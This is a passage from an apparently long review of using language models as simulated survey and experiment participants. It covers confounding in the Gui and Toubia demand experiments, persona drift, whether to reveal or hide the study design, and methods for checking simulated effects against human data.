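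*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* ran such a cycle on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations, also at a temperature of 0.8. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages, which were used to tune a fresh copy of the base model. Rare linguistic forms disappeared before common ones. Without filtering, a score for how systematically sentence structure matched meaning rose to 0.47 and then fell to 0.31. Keeping the best 70% of the passages prevented this decline, while keeping a random 70% did not. A separate model judged the passages on tasks such as answering questions about the text. A similar filter would keep a neglected country in the output only if it checked for that country, since a fluent answer with an American setting would pass a general test of quality.

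Narrow output can also harm another model trained on it. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 mathematics problems each, then used the problems to tune three small Qwen models. The models' average accuracy on mathematics tests fell from 32.8% to 30.6% when the problems came from direct requests, but rose to 36.1% when they came from verbalized sampling.

These two experiments show that training on generated text can reduce variety and that later models can inherit the loss, but neither measured assumptions about countries or dates. It is unknown whether the defaults of today's commercial assistants arose this way, and outsiders can't test it without knowing how much of the training data came from earlier models.

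## How an unstated setting distorts a simulated experiment

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of people in surveys and experiments. They write versions of a prompt that differ in one detail, the treatment, and compare the answers. A wrong assumption about the setting doesn't necessarily spoil the comparison. For example, if a model overstates the purchase rate by the same amount at every price, the error disappears when the researcher subtracts the rate at one price from the rate at another. For errors to cancel this way, the model must not systematically favour one version of the treatment over another, a condition that *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) credits to Perkowski. The condition can fail when the treatment changes what the model assumes about the setting.

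### What random assignment protects

Suppose a retailer wants to know how a higher price would affect sales of a soft drink. Comparing branches that charge more with branches that charge less could mislead the retailer, because their customers may differ in income and habits. The retailer therefore sets each shopper's price at random. The shoppers' incomes and habits existed before the price was set, so the price can't change them. In a large sample, shoppers who see $4 resemble those who see $6, and any difference in purchases beyond chance comes from the price.

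When a prompt doesn't describe a simulated shopper's income or habits, the model may infer them from the price. A higher price, such as $6, may lead it to answer as a richer customer would, or as someone in a more expensive shop. Randomizing the prices doesn't prevent this, because the simulated shoppers differ only after the model has read the price. The experiment still measures the effect of changing a number in the prompt, but that may not be the effect of changing the price alone. This problem is called confounding, where an unstated factor changes along with the treatment and the researcher mistakes its effect for the treatment's.

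Human studies have a milder version of the problem. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that people who read about an imaginary situation also fill in what it leaves out. Describing a country as "a democracy", for example, changes where they think it is. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) discusses a simulated manager who is hiring a dishwasher and may infer the going wage from what the applicants ask for. Human managers might do the same. But random assignment ensures that a human participant's own age, income and past purchases don't depend on the treatment, whereas a simulated participant's can.

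### The demand experiment

Gui and Toubia tested simulated shoppers against one of the most reliable patterns in economics, that people buy less of a product as its price rises. In the November 2025 revision of their work, they took a popular product from each of 40 categories, such as soup, batteries and toilet paper, and set 11 prices for each product, from zero to twice its regular price. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to act as a customer and say whether it would buy. They collected 50 answers for each product at each price, or 22,000 decisions in total. The prompts were blinded, meaning that they hid the experimental design. Each one gave a single price and didn't mention that the researchers were varying it.

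For comparison, Gui and Toubia ran a preregistered survey of 1,000 people and excluded nine of them. Each person said whether they would buy each of the 40 products at a randomly drawn price, which gave about 90 human answers for each product at each price.

As the price rose, the human purchase rate fell steadily, while GPT-4o-mini's rose at first and then fell. Taken literally, this result means the simulated customers were less willing to buy a free product than a moderately priced one.

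The first version of the work, from 2023, found a different distortion in GPT-4. The model rated its likelihood of buying from 0 to 100, and its rating for a pack of Coca-Cola stayed the same when the price doubled from $2 to $4. Averaged over 40 categories, a 1% rise in price lowered purchases by about 0.14%, whereas studies of real sales typically find a fall of 1.8% to 3%.

The survey is a useful but imperfect benchmark. Its answers are hypothetical, and people may say they would buy things that they would not buy in a store. Participants also saw 40 prices each, ranging from free to double the usual amount, so they may soon have realised that researchers were setting the prices artificially. GPT-4o-mini was given one price at a time and had no such clue, so some of the gap between the two curves could come from what people learned during the survey.

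### What changed along with the price

Gui and Toubia used fill-in-the-blank elicitation to see what else the model assumed. One prompt described a grocery store, a product and its price, then left a blank for the price of a similar product from a different brand. The model filled in a higher price when the stated price was higher. A second prompt left a blank for the number of days until the product expired, and those answers also varied with the price.

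A longer form had blanks for details including the customer's age, income, household, grocery budget and purchase history. Many of the resulting correlations were realistic, such as larger grocery budgets for richer households. But the stated price also correlated with the customer's purchase history.

A price drawn at random today can't change what someone bought last month. In the form, the blanks for past purchases and for the price the customer last saw came before the current price, but the order makes no difference because the model reads the whole form before it fills in the first blank. The 2023 version found similar effects in GPT-4, where raising the price of Coca-Cola changed the model's answers about the drink's price in nearby shops and even about the temperature outside.

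### A worked example with two stores

This kind of assumption can flatten a demand curve. Suppose, for example, that a discount store and a premium store sell the same drink. The table gives invented figures for the share of shoppers who buy it at each price.

| Setting | $4 | $6 | Effect of the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount store | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Premium store | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
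| Even mix of stores at both prices | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Model assumes a premium store with probability 0.2 at $4 and 0.8 at $6 | 0.64 | 0.46 | −0.18 |

The prompt doesn't say which store the shopper is in, so the model's answer averages the two stores' purchase rates, weighted by how likely each store is at that price. The average is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.64 at $4 and 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.46 at $6. The higher price seems to lower the purchase rate by 0.18 instead of 0.30, even though the model has the right rate for each store at each price. The effect shrinks by 0.12 because the higher price also makes a premium store 0.60 more likely, and the purchase rate there is 0.20 higher (0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12).

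A wrong assumption that stayed constant across prices would not bias the estimated effect here. If the model gave the premium store a probability of 0.8 at both prices, its rates would be 0.76 and 0.46. Both would be 0.06 too high, so the estimated effect would still be −0.30. The errors cancel only because price has the same effect in both stores. If premium shoppers cared less about price, a constant but wrong probability would also bias the estimate.

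Gui and Toubia express the problem in the form that economists use. Let purchases be Y = βD + U, where D is the price, β is its true effect per dollar and U is everything else that affects purchases. Comparing purchases at different prices then gives

β + Cov(U, D) / Var(D)

In the example, β is −0.15. Two equally common prices of $4 and $6 have a variance of 1, and the covariance between the store's contribution and the price is 0.06, so the estimate is −0.15 + 0.06 = −0.09 per dollar, or −0.18 for the $2 rise. The second term is zero if the store is unrelated to the price or has no effect on purchases.

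Confounding flattens a demand curve more easily than it reverses one. Even if a model were certain that the store was a discount store at $4 and a premium store at $6, its purchase rate would still fall from 0.60 to 0.50. Purchases rise with price only if the change in the assumed setting raises them by more than the higher price lowers them. If the premium store's rates were 0.95 at $4 and 0.65 at $6, for example, the model's purchase rate would rise from 0.60 to 0.65. Explaining the rising part of GPT-4o-mini's curve therefore requires a stronger assumption than explaining GPT-4's nearly flat curve. The assumption that a very cheap yogurt is about to expire might be strong enough.

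### Two questions behind one prompt

The figure of −0.18 is the right answer to a different question. Suppose premium and discount stores are equally common, and that a drink costs $6 in premium stores 80% of the time and in discount stores 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a shopper who sees a price of $6 is in a premium store with probability 0.8, and one who sees $4 is in a premium store with probability 0.2. A forecaster who knows only that a shopper saw a $6 drink should therefore assign a probability of 0.46 to a purchase.

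Statisticians write this quantity P(Y|D), the probability of the outcome given that the treatment happened to have a certain value. It is the observational reading of the prompt. An experimenter wants the interventional reading, P(Y|do(D)), which is the probability of the outcome if someone sets the treatment from outside. The two differ only in how they weight the settings:

P(Y|D = d) = Σ P(Y|d, c) P(c|d)

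P(Y|do(D = d)) = Σ P(Y|d, c) π(c)

The first reading uses the stores where that price usually occurs, while the second uses the target distribution, which stays the same at every price. The first reading gives 0.46 at $6 and 0.64 at $4, and the second gives 0.40 at $6 and 0.70 at $4.

The prompt "The drink costs $6. Would you buy it?" could express either question. The 2023 version of Gui and Toubia's paper lists three reasons a price might vary in a model's training data: a shop may be following a demand forecast, randomising the price of one product, or randomising prices across a whole category. Each reason implies something different about the competing products, and the prompt doesn't mention any of them.

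Gui and Toubia call a way of writing prompts ambiguous if it turns two questions with different correct answers into the same prompt. They prove that no language model can then answer all the questions correctly. Let Q₁ be the forecaster's question and Q₂ the experimenter's, with correct answers a₁ = 0.46 and a₂ = 0.40. Let s be the rule that turns a question into a query, and f the model, which turns a query into an answer. The proof has three steps:

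1. The rule is ambiguous, so s(Q₁) = s(Q₂) = q.
2. Suppose the model answers the first question correctly, so that f(q) = a₁.
3. Its answer to the second question is then f(s(Q₂)) = f(q) = a₁, which is wrong because a₁ ≠ a₂.

Random sampling doesn't solve this problem, because one query produces one distribution of answers, which can match at most one of two different distributions. The proof holds however the model works, provided the model gives a single answer. A reply that stated the purchase rate under both readings would be right for both questions.

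The proof doesn't show which reading a model will adopt or how large the error will be. A model that always adopted the interventional reading would be consistent with the proof and would serve every experimenter well. Gui and Toubia expect the observational reading for a separate reason, which is that most training data record what happened rather than the results of experiments, so a model will probably reproduce the patterns in those records. How far any particular model does so has to be tested.

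### Other experiments and newer models

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the closest replication outside pricing. It tested six models, including Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash. In one experiment, a simulated American with a given age and sex read a statement suggesting that illegal immigration should be either a high or a low priority for the government, then gave an opinion. In another, the simulated person asked a chatbot to recommend a book or a film, and the chatbot described a particular one positively or negatively. The outcome was how likely the person was to read or watch it.

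Lin and colleagues also asked the simulated people about traits the treatment should not affect, such as race and citizenship. Epidemiologists call these negative control outcomes. If a different statement about immigration changes how many simulated people say they are Black, the two groups no longer contain the same kinds of people. Lin and colleagues call this user drift and measure it by the total variation distance between the two groups' answers. They found substantial drift across models and experiments, although GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 4B showed very little in the film test.

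Chance accounts for part of these distances. Most models had 30 trials per person for each version of the treatment. If a simulated person gives each of two answers half the time, the average distance would be about 0.10 even without drift. Gemini 3 Flash had only five trials, which raises that figure to about 0.25. The treatment might also have a real effect on the answers to some control questions. For example, a statement that mentions national security could change how much priority people give to terrorism. Race and citizenship are safer controls, but for some models demographic answers like these changed little in the book test.

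A second result supports the idea that drift affected the main outcomes. As Lin and colleagues fixed more facts about each person, the estimated treatment effects changed at first and then levelled off. If the two groups had been alike from the start, fixing those facts should have made little difference. But the experiments had no human benchmark, so they can't show whether the later estimates were more accurate.

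Better models may not solve the problem. The two models that drifted least in the film test were the smallest and oldest, and Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger models infer more about a person from the context. But the evidence is mixed, because Gemma 3 4B, a small model, drifted the most in the immigration survey.

The treatment can also be a trait of the simulated person. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed a described user's attitude to risk and found that unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case, changed with it in all 13 models they tested. They then gave five open-weight models a choice between a volatile investment fund and a stable one. The prompts said that the user had no colour preference and that the funds' brochure colours were random. When the volatile fund's brochure was vivid and the stable fund's muted,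 making the user risk-seeking raised the probability of choosing the volatile fund by 95.0 percentage points. With the colours swapped, the effect was 69.5 points. Three of the five models had a large gap between the two colour arrangements, and the other two had almost none.

Sometimes the researcher introduces the confounding. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a psychology study by Li and Qi that used Chinese prompts for simulated Chinese participants and English prompts for simulated Americans. Any difference between the groups could come from the assigned culture or the prompt language. Language is a plausible explanation because, in the jurisdiction audit by Wang and Suresh, switching it was enough to change which country's rules the models applied.

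Some newer models no longer show the most obvious symptom, demand that does not clearly fall as the price rises. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers and lakes at a given annual tax. For a household with an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 always recommended a yes vote, even at $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini, the model in the demand experiment, recommended yes 87% of the time at that price. Demand fell clearly with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which recommended yes 0% and 8% of the time at $3,000.

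This experiment tested advice, not simulated shoppers, and a general tendency to say yes could also explain the flat curves. A falling curve does not rule out confounding either, since the biased curve in the two-store example also falls, but by less than it should. Detecting that kind of bias requires a benchmark for the size of the effect as well as its direction.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) summarises more favourable evidence from Hewitt and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to predict the results of survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and about as strongly for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data. But the correlations were low for field experiments and for differences in effect between demographic groups.

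So confounding doesn't make every simulated experiment useless, and it should be small when the treatment reveals little about the setting. But a high correlation between simulated and true effects doesn't show that the simulated effects are the right size. The correlation would be perfect even if every simulated effect were 60% of its true size, as in the two-store example. Realistic individual answers are even weaker evidence, and *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that they don't imply accurate effects.

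### Did the assumptions produce the answers?

The fill-in-the-blank results show that a model links higher prices to other facts when it is asked about them, but not that it used those facts when deciding whether to buy. In the simplest version, the competing price and the purchase decision came from separate prompts. In the longer form, the model gave both in one reply, with the decision last. But it had first written down assumptions that it wouldn't have to state in response to an ordinary purchase prompt, and doing so may have changed its decision.

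As with the stated and implied years, a model's choices can differ from what it reports. When asked, the models that Ren and colleagues tested usually reported correctly that a user had no colour preference, but they often let the user's attitude to risk influence the choice of colour. Alexander and Kling found a similar mismatch in Claude Haiku 4.5. It advised one household to vote yes at $3,000, but when asked for the highest tax a richer household should accept, it gave median answers between $575 and $1,650 a year.

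A different assumption may explain part of the inverted U. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) repeated the demand experiment with GPT-4o, asking it to reason step by step, and got the same shape. The model's written reasoning suggests that it treated a price of zero as a probable mistake and declined to buy. The treatment is still changing the assumed setting, but through a suspected pricing error rather than through competing products. This could explain the low purchase rate at zero, but not any rise between prices above zero.

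Models can also infer too little from a treatment. In another experiment that Kong and colleagues simulated, a long wait suggests a good product because some of the customers already in the queue know its quality. People make this inference, but GPT-4o ignored what the queue implied and weighed the wait against the product's average value.

One way to test the causal account is to hold the suspected factor constant. In the 2023 version of the demand experiment, stating the competing price made GPT-4's demand curve more realistic, which suggests that an assumed competing price had partly caused the unrealistic curve. The test isn't conclusive, because the extra sentence also gives the customer something to compare the price with.

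A researcher could also check whether the assumptions are strong enough to explain the distortion. In the two-store example, the researcher would ask the model which store the shopper is in at each price, ask for the purchase rate with each store named, and combine the answers with the mixture formula. If the assumed store is responsible, the result should match the answers to the original prompt, 0.64 and 0.46. If the original prompt instead gives 0.70 and 0.40, the model changes the store only when asked about stores. A mismatch would not be conclusive, however, because Filbry and colleagues found that models often give inconsistent probabilities in separate chats.

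The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Ren and colleagues blocked parts of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier text, in five open-weight models. When the models could not use the description of the user's attitude to risk while comparing two options, the unwanted shift in unrelated choices fell by 72% to 88%. Stopping that description from affecting how the models processed the statement of no preference did not reliably reduce the shift, and in most of the models increased it. The choice of colour therefore seems to depend directly on the description of risk, and not on a revised estimate of the user's taste.

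If prices work the same way, GPT-4o-mini may have linked the price directly to buying, without first assuming a competing price. The demand curve would be just as misleading, but stating the competing price would do less to correct it.

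## Adding details or revealing the design to correct a simulated experiment

If a model infers a richer shopper or a more expensive store from a higher price, a researcher can try to correct this by stating the shopper's income and the type of store in the prompt, which leaves the model less to infer from the price. The researcher can also tell the model that a survey drew the price at random, so the price is not evidence about the shopper or the store. In the mixture formula, adding details narrows the range of settings the model can assume, while revealing the design is meant to make the model use the same distribution, π(c), at every price.

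### Describing the shopper

Market research firms already sell simulated surveys based on personas, which are descriptions of invented people. Gui and Toubia first had GPT-4o-mini generate 500 customer personas for each product, each with an age, gender, education, income, occupation and six other facts. They left the price blank in this prompt, so the price couldn't influence who the customers were. The model then simulated whether each customer would buy the product at each of the 11 prices.

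These personas brought the average demand curve closer to the human one, but part of the distortion remained. This isn't surprising, because the personas described the shopper but not the store, the competing products or past purchases.

Personas can also correct a false positive. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) simulated three psychology experiments with and without them. One tested reactive devaluation, the tendency to value an offer less because an opponent made it. The human participants showed no such effect, but it appeared in the simulation without personas. It did not appear when personas were added. In the other two experiments, both versions reproduced the human effect, and personas brought the spread of answers closer to the human spread.

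### Stating the rival's price

To hold part of the store's circumstances constant as well, Gui and Toubia added a sentence to the prompt for a pack of Coca-Cola, saying that a similar product from another brand cost $8.26, which was also the cola's regular price. The simulated customers then bought the cola if it cost no more than its rival and refused if it cost more, so demand fell in a single step. Real demand should fall gradually, because customers differ in how much they like cola and many never check the other price.

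The temperature of 0 that Gui and Toubia used for these decisions doesn't explain the step. Even if each customer's answers never vary, 500 customers with different incomes and households should have different limits. A single step means nearly all of them had the same limit. Because the rival's price equalled the cola's regular price, the result doesn't show which one the model used as the limit. A researcher could find out by changing the rival's price to $6 and checking whether the step moved with it.

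Gui and Toubia attribute the step to focalism, giving a factor too much weight because it has been mentioned. People do this too. When a survey lists a product's minor features beside its major ones, respondents pay more attention to the minor ones than they would in a shop.

In a human study, a researcher can adjust for income after participants decide, so the adjustment can't affect their decisions. A simulated customer reads about income before deciding, so that detail can influence the decision. In the equation Y = βD + U, adding details may remove the unwanted link between the price D and the other influences U. But it may also replace β, the effect of price on an ordinary shopper, with the effect on someone who has just been told the rival's price.

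Varying the rival's price from one simulated customer to the next would smooth the demand curve. Gui and Toubia object that the result would no longer describe any particular store, where every customer faces the same rival price and demand still falls gradually.

### From 14 details to 30

Gui and Toubia also tested how accuracy changes as the description of a customer grows. They used a panel of people who had taken the same pricing survey and a series of psychological tests. The first prompts gave 14 demographic facts about each person. Later prompts added test scores in 11 steps, up to 30 details. They measured error as the average gap between the simulated and human purchase rates over all products and prices.

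| Details in the prompt | Added since the row above | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Demographic facts | 0.225 |
| 15 | Difficulty with spending, or with controlling it | 0.097 |
| 17 | Two measures of impatience | 0.099 |
| 18 | Risk aversion | 0.141 |
| 21 | Loss aversion, financial literacy, numeracy | 0.171 |
| 25 | Mental accounting, two decision-making styles, environmental attitudes | 0.203 |
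| 30 | Five personality traits | 0.193 |

The whole improvement came from a single score that measures how hard people find it to spend money or to stop spending, which is directly relevant to whether they buy things. The error then doubled as the prompt grew, but it still ended lower than when the prompt included only demographic facts.

Focalism could explain the rise, since a score that hardly affects grocery shopping may affect the answer once the prompt mentions it. Gui and Toubia say only that this may be the cause. They added the scores in one fixed order, so the test can't separate the effect of how many details they added from the effect of which ones. The largest rise, 0.042, came from adding the risk aversion score. That score is based on choices between a sure amount and a lottery, but the model may have misread it as a general reluctance to buy. Adding the scores in random orders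 would show whether length itself does harm. Adding an irrelevant fact, such as shoe size, would test focalism more cleanly, because any change in purchases would then come from the mention alone.

Extra details can also make the question more ambiguous. Gui and Toubia give the example of a shopper who has read an article about sugar and health and now sees cola with 39 grams of sugar per can, a price of $4.99 and a soda tax. The prompt doesn't specify whether the researcher varied the price, the article or the sugar information, and the facts held fixed differ in each case.

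### Telling the model how the price was set

An unblinded prompt supplies this missing information. In Gui and Toubia's comparison, the blinded prompt tells the model that it is a customer and should fill in the blank. The unblinded prompt tells the model that it is an expert in predicting customer behaviour. It explains that a customer is answering a survey in which the price is random, with every value between a stated minimum and maximum equally likely. It adds that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know that it was chosen at random. The same survey question follows in both prompts.

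The unblinded prompt reduced GPT-4o-mini's error from 0.532 to 0.397. Every other model tested also improved, by between 1% and just over 60%. These were all OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, and included reasoning models.

An error of 0.397 is still very large, since the simulated purchase rate missed the human one by an average of about 40 percentage points. The blinded error is worse than it may look, because guessing 50% for every product at every price could never give an average error above 0.5. The best prompt in the test of added details had an error of 0.097. That test used different people and prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that revealing the design works better than adding one well-chosen detail.

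The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of revealing the design, because the unblinded prompt changes the model's role from customer to forecaster. A model could also use the price range to judge whether $12 is expensive for the cola while ignoring the statement that the price is random, since the prices ran from zero to $16.52 and the midpoint is the regular price of $8.26.

### Revealing the design during fine-tuning

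Gui and Toubia then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the human answers to their survey. They divided the 40 products into four groups, such as beverages and household supplies, then trained the model on three groups and tested it on the fourth. They repeated the training with an additional 10,000 records from Amazon shoppers. These records were irrelevant to the survey and misleading, because they contained purchases but no refusals.

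| Training data | Training prompts | Error with blinded test prompts | Error with unblinded test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey | Blinded | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey | Unblinded | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon | Blinded | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon | Unblinded | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Training on human answers reduced the error far more than revealing the design did. Using unblinded prompts for both training and testing reduced the error further, from 0.134 to 0.113. This is closer to the best possible result than it seems, because each comparison uses only about 90 human answers and 50 simulated ones, and even a perfect simulator would have an error of up to about 0.07 by chance.

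The Amazon records hurt accuracy most when both the training and test prompts were blinded. Gui and Toubia argue that information about where the data came from lets the model rely on the experiment and discount the rest. A simpler possible explanation is that the model had little to distinguish the Amazon examples from the blinded survey prompts, since both began with the same instruction to act as a customer, while the unblinded prompts looked different. Even a model trained only on blinded prompts had an error of just 0.126 when the test prompt was unblinded. Replacing the description of the randomization with an arbitrary label, such as "dataset A", would show whether the model used the description or only needed a way to distinguish the two sources.

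### The case for hiding the design

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) gives the opposite advice for simulations of social behaviour. Its unawareness requirement is that the simulated people, called agents, should not know the hypothesis, the design or how the researcher will judge the results. Human participants who guess the purpose of a study may behave as they think the researcher wants, and the training data of language models includes descriptions of many classic experiments and their results. PIMMUR stands for six requirements: profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism. The September 2026 version audits 576 studies from 350 papers in which several agents interact.

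The audit gave each study's instructions to six frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to identify the experiment and its expected outcome. Three models judged the answers. The six models recognized the aim in 65.2% of cases. The rate was about 95% for bargaining games, 62% for simulated markets and 8% for crowd movement. An earlier review of 39 papers found a rate of 50.8% with older models. The audit concludes that more capable models are less suitable for these experiments, but the two rates come from different sets of studies as well as different models.

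A model that can identify an experiment when asked may not do so unprompted, and recognising the experiment may not change its behaviour. The audit's best evidence that recognition does change behaviour comes from a simulation of friendship and enmity in groups of three agents. In balance theory, such a group is stable if, for example, two friends share an enemy. The original prompts stated who was friends with whom, then asked whether each new opinion would be positive or negative. Some agents cited the theory in their reasoning, and 60.7% of the groups ended up balanced. In a redesigned version, agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, and the share of balanced groups fell to 34.4%.

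The redesign changed more than awareness, just as Gui and Toubia's unblinded prompt changed more than disclosure. The audit reports a fall of 14 points when agents received distinct profiles and 26 points when the prompts concealed the theory. Since 26 points is the whole difference between the two designs, the 26 may include the 14, leaving only about 12 for concealment. Concealing the theory also removed the labels for agents' relationships, which alone could make balance harder to reach. The comparison is between two simulations, so it doesn't show which is closer to the behaviour of human groups.

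### Naming a famous experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested awareness more directly by comparing prompts that named an experiment with prompts that presented the same task as routine. One task in the benchmark, PsyAgentBench, came from Solomon Asch's conformity study. A participant judges which line matches another in length after several people, secretly working with the experimenter, have all given the same wrong answer. People follow the group about 37% of the time.

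With the routine prompt, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never conformed in 120 trials. When the prompt called the task a replication of the Asch experiment, it conformed in 83.3% of trials. Some of its replies gave the correct length and then deliberately chose the group's answer. Two Llama models conformed in less than 1% of trials with either prompt.

Hiding the experiment's name therefore didn't make gpt-oss-120B behave like a person. It conformed far less often than people do with the routine prompt, and more than twice as often with the named one. The closest match came from a version that named the experiment but replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols. The model conformed in 39.2% of those trials, almost the human rate, but it never conformed on the same task without the name. A model's average can therefore match human data even when its behaviour depends on a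 label that would never appear outside the experiment.

The effect of naming also depended on the experiment. Naming raised gpt-oss-120B's framing effect from 0.02 to 0.62, compared with about 0.50 in people. This effect is the tendency to prefer a sure gain but gamble to avoid a loss. Naming produced no sunk-cost effect, which is the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent. It barely changed anchoring, the influence of an arbitrary number on an estimate.

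### Forecasters and participants

The conflicting advice may apply to different tasks. Gui and Toubia's unblinded model forecasts the decision of a customer who doesn't know the design. A human forecaster would need to know how the survey chose its prices, and could be told without the customer finding out. The model in the conformity test acts as the participant, so the participant knows whatever the prompt reveals. On this view, a researcher may describe the design to a model that forecasts but should hide it from a model that acts as a participant.

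Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, similarly distinguishes forecasting the results of studies from simulating their subjects. Nakajima's example of forecasting is a later version of Hewitt and colleagues' work on survey experiments, in which the forecasts covered 469 effects and tended to overestimate their size. Gui and Toubia list the earlier version among the blinded designs, so a model can forecast results without being told the full design.

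Other work warns that both hiding and revealing the design have drawbacks. *From Prompts to Constructs* notes that unblinding may make it easier to attribute an effect to the treatment but may also alter the psychological process under study. According to *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), a model that isn't told the design may miss how the treatment works, while one that is told may give too much weight to quirks of the set-up.

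The evidence doesn't yet show that the model's role is what matters. The table shows which combinations Gui and Toubia or Bose tested.

| Model's role | Design hidden | Randomization described | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Demand error 0.532; conformity 0% | Not tested | Conformity 83.3% |
| Forecaster | Not tested | Demand error 0.397 | Not tested |

The two studies differ in what they reveal as well as in the model's role. Gui and Toubia described how the survey drew its prices, whereas the name "Asch" also points to a well-known result. Gui and Toubia's unblinded prompt may still hint at a known result, because a model that recognizes a pricing experiment could reproduce the textbook rule that demand falls as price rises without correcting its assumptions about the shopper or the store.

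A better test would run all six combinations on the same experiment and compare the results with new human data. If the distinction between roles is right, describing the randomization should reduce the forecaster's error but not the participant's. If the forecaster does equally well without the description, the change of role explains the improvement. If the participant also improves, the rule against awareness is too broad. The experiment should be unpublished so that a model can't recall the result, and ideally the result should be surprising so that a model can't guess it.

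Gui and Toubia's fill-in-the-blank questions could test whether an unblinded prompt removes the confounding. If it does, the model's answers about the rival's price and the customer's past purchases should no longer vary with the price. Bose proposes telling simulated participants the wrong name for the experiment, for example by calling a conformity task an anchoring study. This would show whether the model responds to the label or recognizes the task itself. The PIMMUR audit suggests using models trained only on historical text, which should not include experiments devised later. The models it names have only 4 to 13 billion parameters, so weak results could reflect their limited ability.

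### Checking the effect as well as the averages

Until such tests exist, researchers who use either correction need to check the simulation against people, and the check should cover the quantity they want to know. Nakajima shows that a check on averages can establish little about a treatment's effect. Sixteen GPT-4.1 personas played a repeated game in which they could cooperate or not. In three of four conditions, their average cooperation fell within a range set in advance, and in the fourth it just missed. But the treatment, raising the chance of another round from 10% to 90%, increased cooperation by an estimated 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −17 to +33, so the simulation did not establish even the direction of the effect.

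Fine-tuning on human data can create the same false confidence. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) simulated two trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, one in Ghana and one in Sweden. Each prompt described the trial, a participant and the treatment that person received. Models trained only on related studies estimated the effect of a Swedish cash payment at 45, 20, 8 and −5 percentage points. The actual effect among the people reserved for testing was 4.7 points.

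The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a pilot sample of 20% of the trial's participants. After this, more than 80% of the predicted vaccination rates differed from the real ones by no more than chance would explain. But the estimated effects of the payment all fell between 1.6 and 2.8 points, close to the 1.6 points observed in the pilot. The models had reproduced the pilot, including its sampling error. Across the five Swedish treatments, the models' typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 points for a forecast that no treatment had any effect.

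Gui and Toubia's error measure has a similar limitation because it compares purchase rates rather than the effect of a price change. If a simulated rate is 0.113 too high at one price and 0.113 too low at another, the estimated effect of changing from one price to the other is wrong by 0.226. Anyone checking the corrected demand curve should therefore also report the error in the price effect.

It should also include treatments that don't work. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a replication of 156 published studies in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people showed none. If both figures held for the same model, a significant simulated effect would be no evidence of a real one.

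Some decisions depend on the spread of answers as well as the average. A shop that knows the average order but not how much orders vary can't tell how often it will run out of stock. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated nine experiments on business decisions with models including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The models often reproduced the direction and significance of the effects, but the distribution of their answers often differed from that of people's. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped in some experiments and hurt in others. Adjusting the temperature and other sampling settings helped more consistently.

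### Combining simulated and human answers

Instead of using human data only to approve or reject a simulation, a researcher can include them in the estimate. *This human study did not involve human subjects* recommends this for research meant to confirm a hypothesis, because resemblance to people in one study can't guarantee unbiased results in the next. One method estimates an average as

human average − λ × (model's average for the same people − model's average for many other people)

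Suppose that 40% of 200 survey participants buy a product, and the model predicts 55% for those participants and 52% for 10,000 other people. With λ, the weight on the difference between the predictions, set to 1, the corrected estimate is 40 − (55 − 52) = 37%. The model's tendency to overpredict affects both averages, so it cancels out. The remaining 3-point difference suggests that the participants were slightly keener to buy than the wider population. The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and it falls towards zero if the predictions carry little information. The two groups must come from the same population, and the model must not have been trained on either. To estimate the effect of a price rise, the researcher needs human answers at both prices.

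This method protects the estimate from the model's bias, but so far it has only slightly reduced the number of human participants needed. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Batistoni and colleagues gained up to 15% in the Swedish trial. An ordinary regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines came within 3 percentage points of the best model's gain for every treatment. A simple statistical model fitted to the same human data is therefore a useful baseline for any corrected simulation.

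### How many people the model is worth

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, express the value of a model's knowledge as a number of human observations. Let e(N) be the average error of a conventional statistical model trained on N people, and e(LLM) the language model's error on the same task. The equivalent sample size is

N* = the smallest N for which e(N) ≤ e(LLM)

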